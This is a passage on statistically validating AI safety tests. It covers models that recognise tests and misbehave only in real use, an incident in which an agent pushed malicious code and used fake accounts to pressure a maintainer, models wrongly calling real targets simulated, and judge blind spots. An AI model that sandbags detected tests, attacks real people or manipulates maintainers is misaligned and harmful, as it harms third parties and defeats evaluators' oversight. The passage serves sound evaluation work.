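The extreme case of a trigger occurs when a model can detect that it's being tested. If it behaves badly only in situations it classifies as real, testing it on more fresh samples won't expose the behavior, because it can detect that those are tests too.

An unsafe assistant can pass the 1% gate even if it recognizes only some of the tests. Suppose it recognizes 90% of test tasks and behaves perfectly on them, but commits violations in 5% of the others. In 2,000 runs it would commit about ten violations, a rate of 0.5% with an upper bound of about 0.85%. It would pass, then commit violations in 5% of real tasks. Testers could find the 5% rate here by counting only the 200 runs in which the assistant showed no sign of recognizing the test, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

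An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, showed how hard it is to interpret a model's beliefs about testing. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, with internet access and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122 runs. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

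*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the challenge in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For a sign-off, this means counting such runs as violations. Otherwise the developers would be excluding failures because of an excuse that was false in this incident.

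Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, and that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of being evaluated. A lower violation rate in the same scenario would fit both explanations. The scenario is also no longer an unused sample, because the incident is now public and later models could learn about it in training.

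Making tests safer can make them less realistic. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it for supply-chain attacks in conversations simulated entirely by language models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it attacked more often than two earlier OpenAI models. The tests put no real person at risk, but a model might more easily recognize that such conversations are simulated. AISI also switched off the filters that normally block attacks, to see what the model would attempt. That is a sensible test of the model, but it doesn't measure the violation rate of the product, which includes the filters. To approve the product, developers need to test the exact combination of model and filters they will release.

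### A judge shared by training and testing

Developers often use a language model to judge whether a run contains a violation. Testing on new tasks won't expose violations that the judge misses, and tuning can make those violations more common if the same judge scored the training runs.

With a 1% limit, it is simplest for people to read all 299 runs. For larger tests, the developers can measure what share of violations the judge catches. If it catches at least 80%, an upper bound of 1% on the rate of flagged runs becomes an upper bound of 1.25% on the rate of actual violations. To get back to 1%, they need 373 runs without a flag instead of 299, plus more to allow for uncertainty in the 80%. The violations used to check the judge should come from the tuned assistant, since an untuned one may fail in ways that are easier to notice. These violations are hard to collect when the tuned assistant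 rarely fails.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how little a few known cases can establish. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged by that search. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

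The search found all four known incidents, but a search that missed half of all incidents would still do so about 6% of the time. The exact 95% upper bound on the share it misses is 53%. Even that is probably too low, because earlier searches had already found these four, so they may be easier to find than most. The judge was also a Claude model assessing other Claude models, and it may share their blind spots. Using a judge from another developer, or having people read a sample of unflagged transcripts, would be a stronger check.

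### Harms too rare to test for

A limit of one in a million requires about three million clean runs. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents. If harms occurred at that rate in a sign-off test of 30,000 runs, the test would show none of them about half the time. (The incidents all came from tests that one partner had built and misconfigured, so this is not a rate that one would expect elsewhere.)

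A report of zero harms is hard to use without the number of runs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed instances. Finding none in 100 independent runs would still be consistent with a true rate of 3%.

Developers can collect more runs by releasing a system in stages and monitoring it. Each stage serves as a test for the next, provided the monitoring would catch the harm and the new users resemble the earlier ones. But however long a system has run without harm, the 95% bound still allows an average of about three harms in the next period of the same length. That may be acceptable for deleted files, but not for a harm that must not happen even once, and more sampling from ordinary use can't change this.

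For such harms, the sign-off has to rest on what the system can do. An assistant without permission to delete files can't delete the wrong one, whatever its violation rate would otherwise be, but someone must still check that the permission system works. After the July incident, AISI likewise concluded that its test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not they behave as expected.
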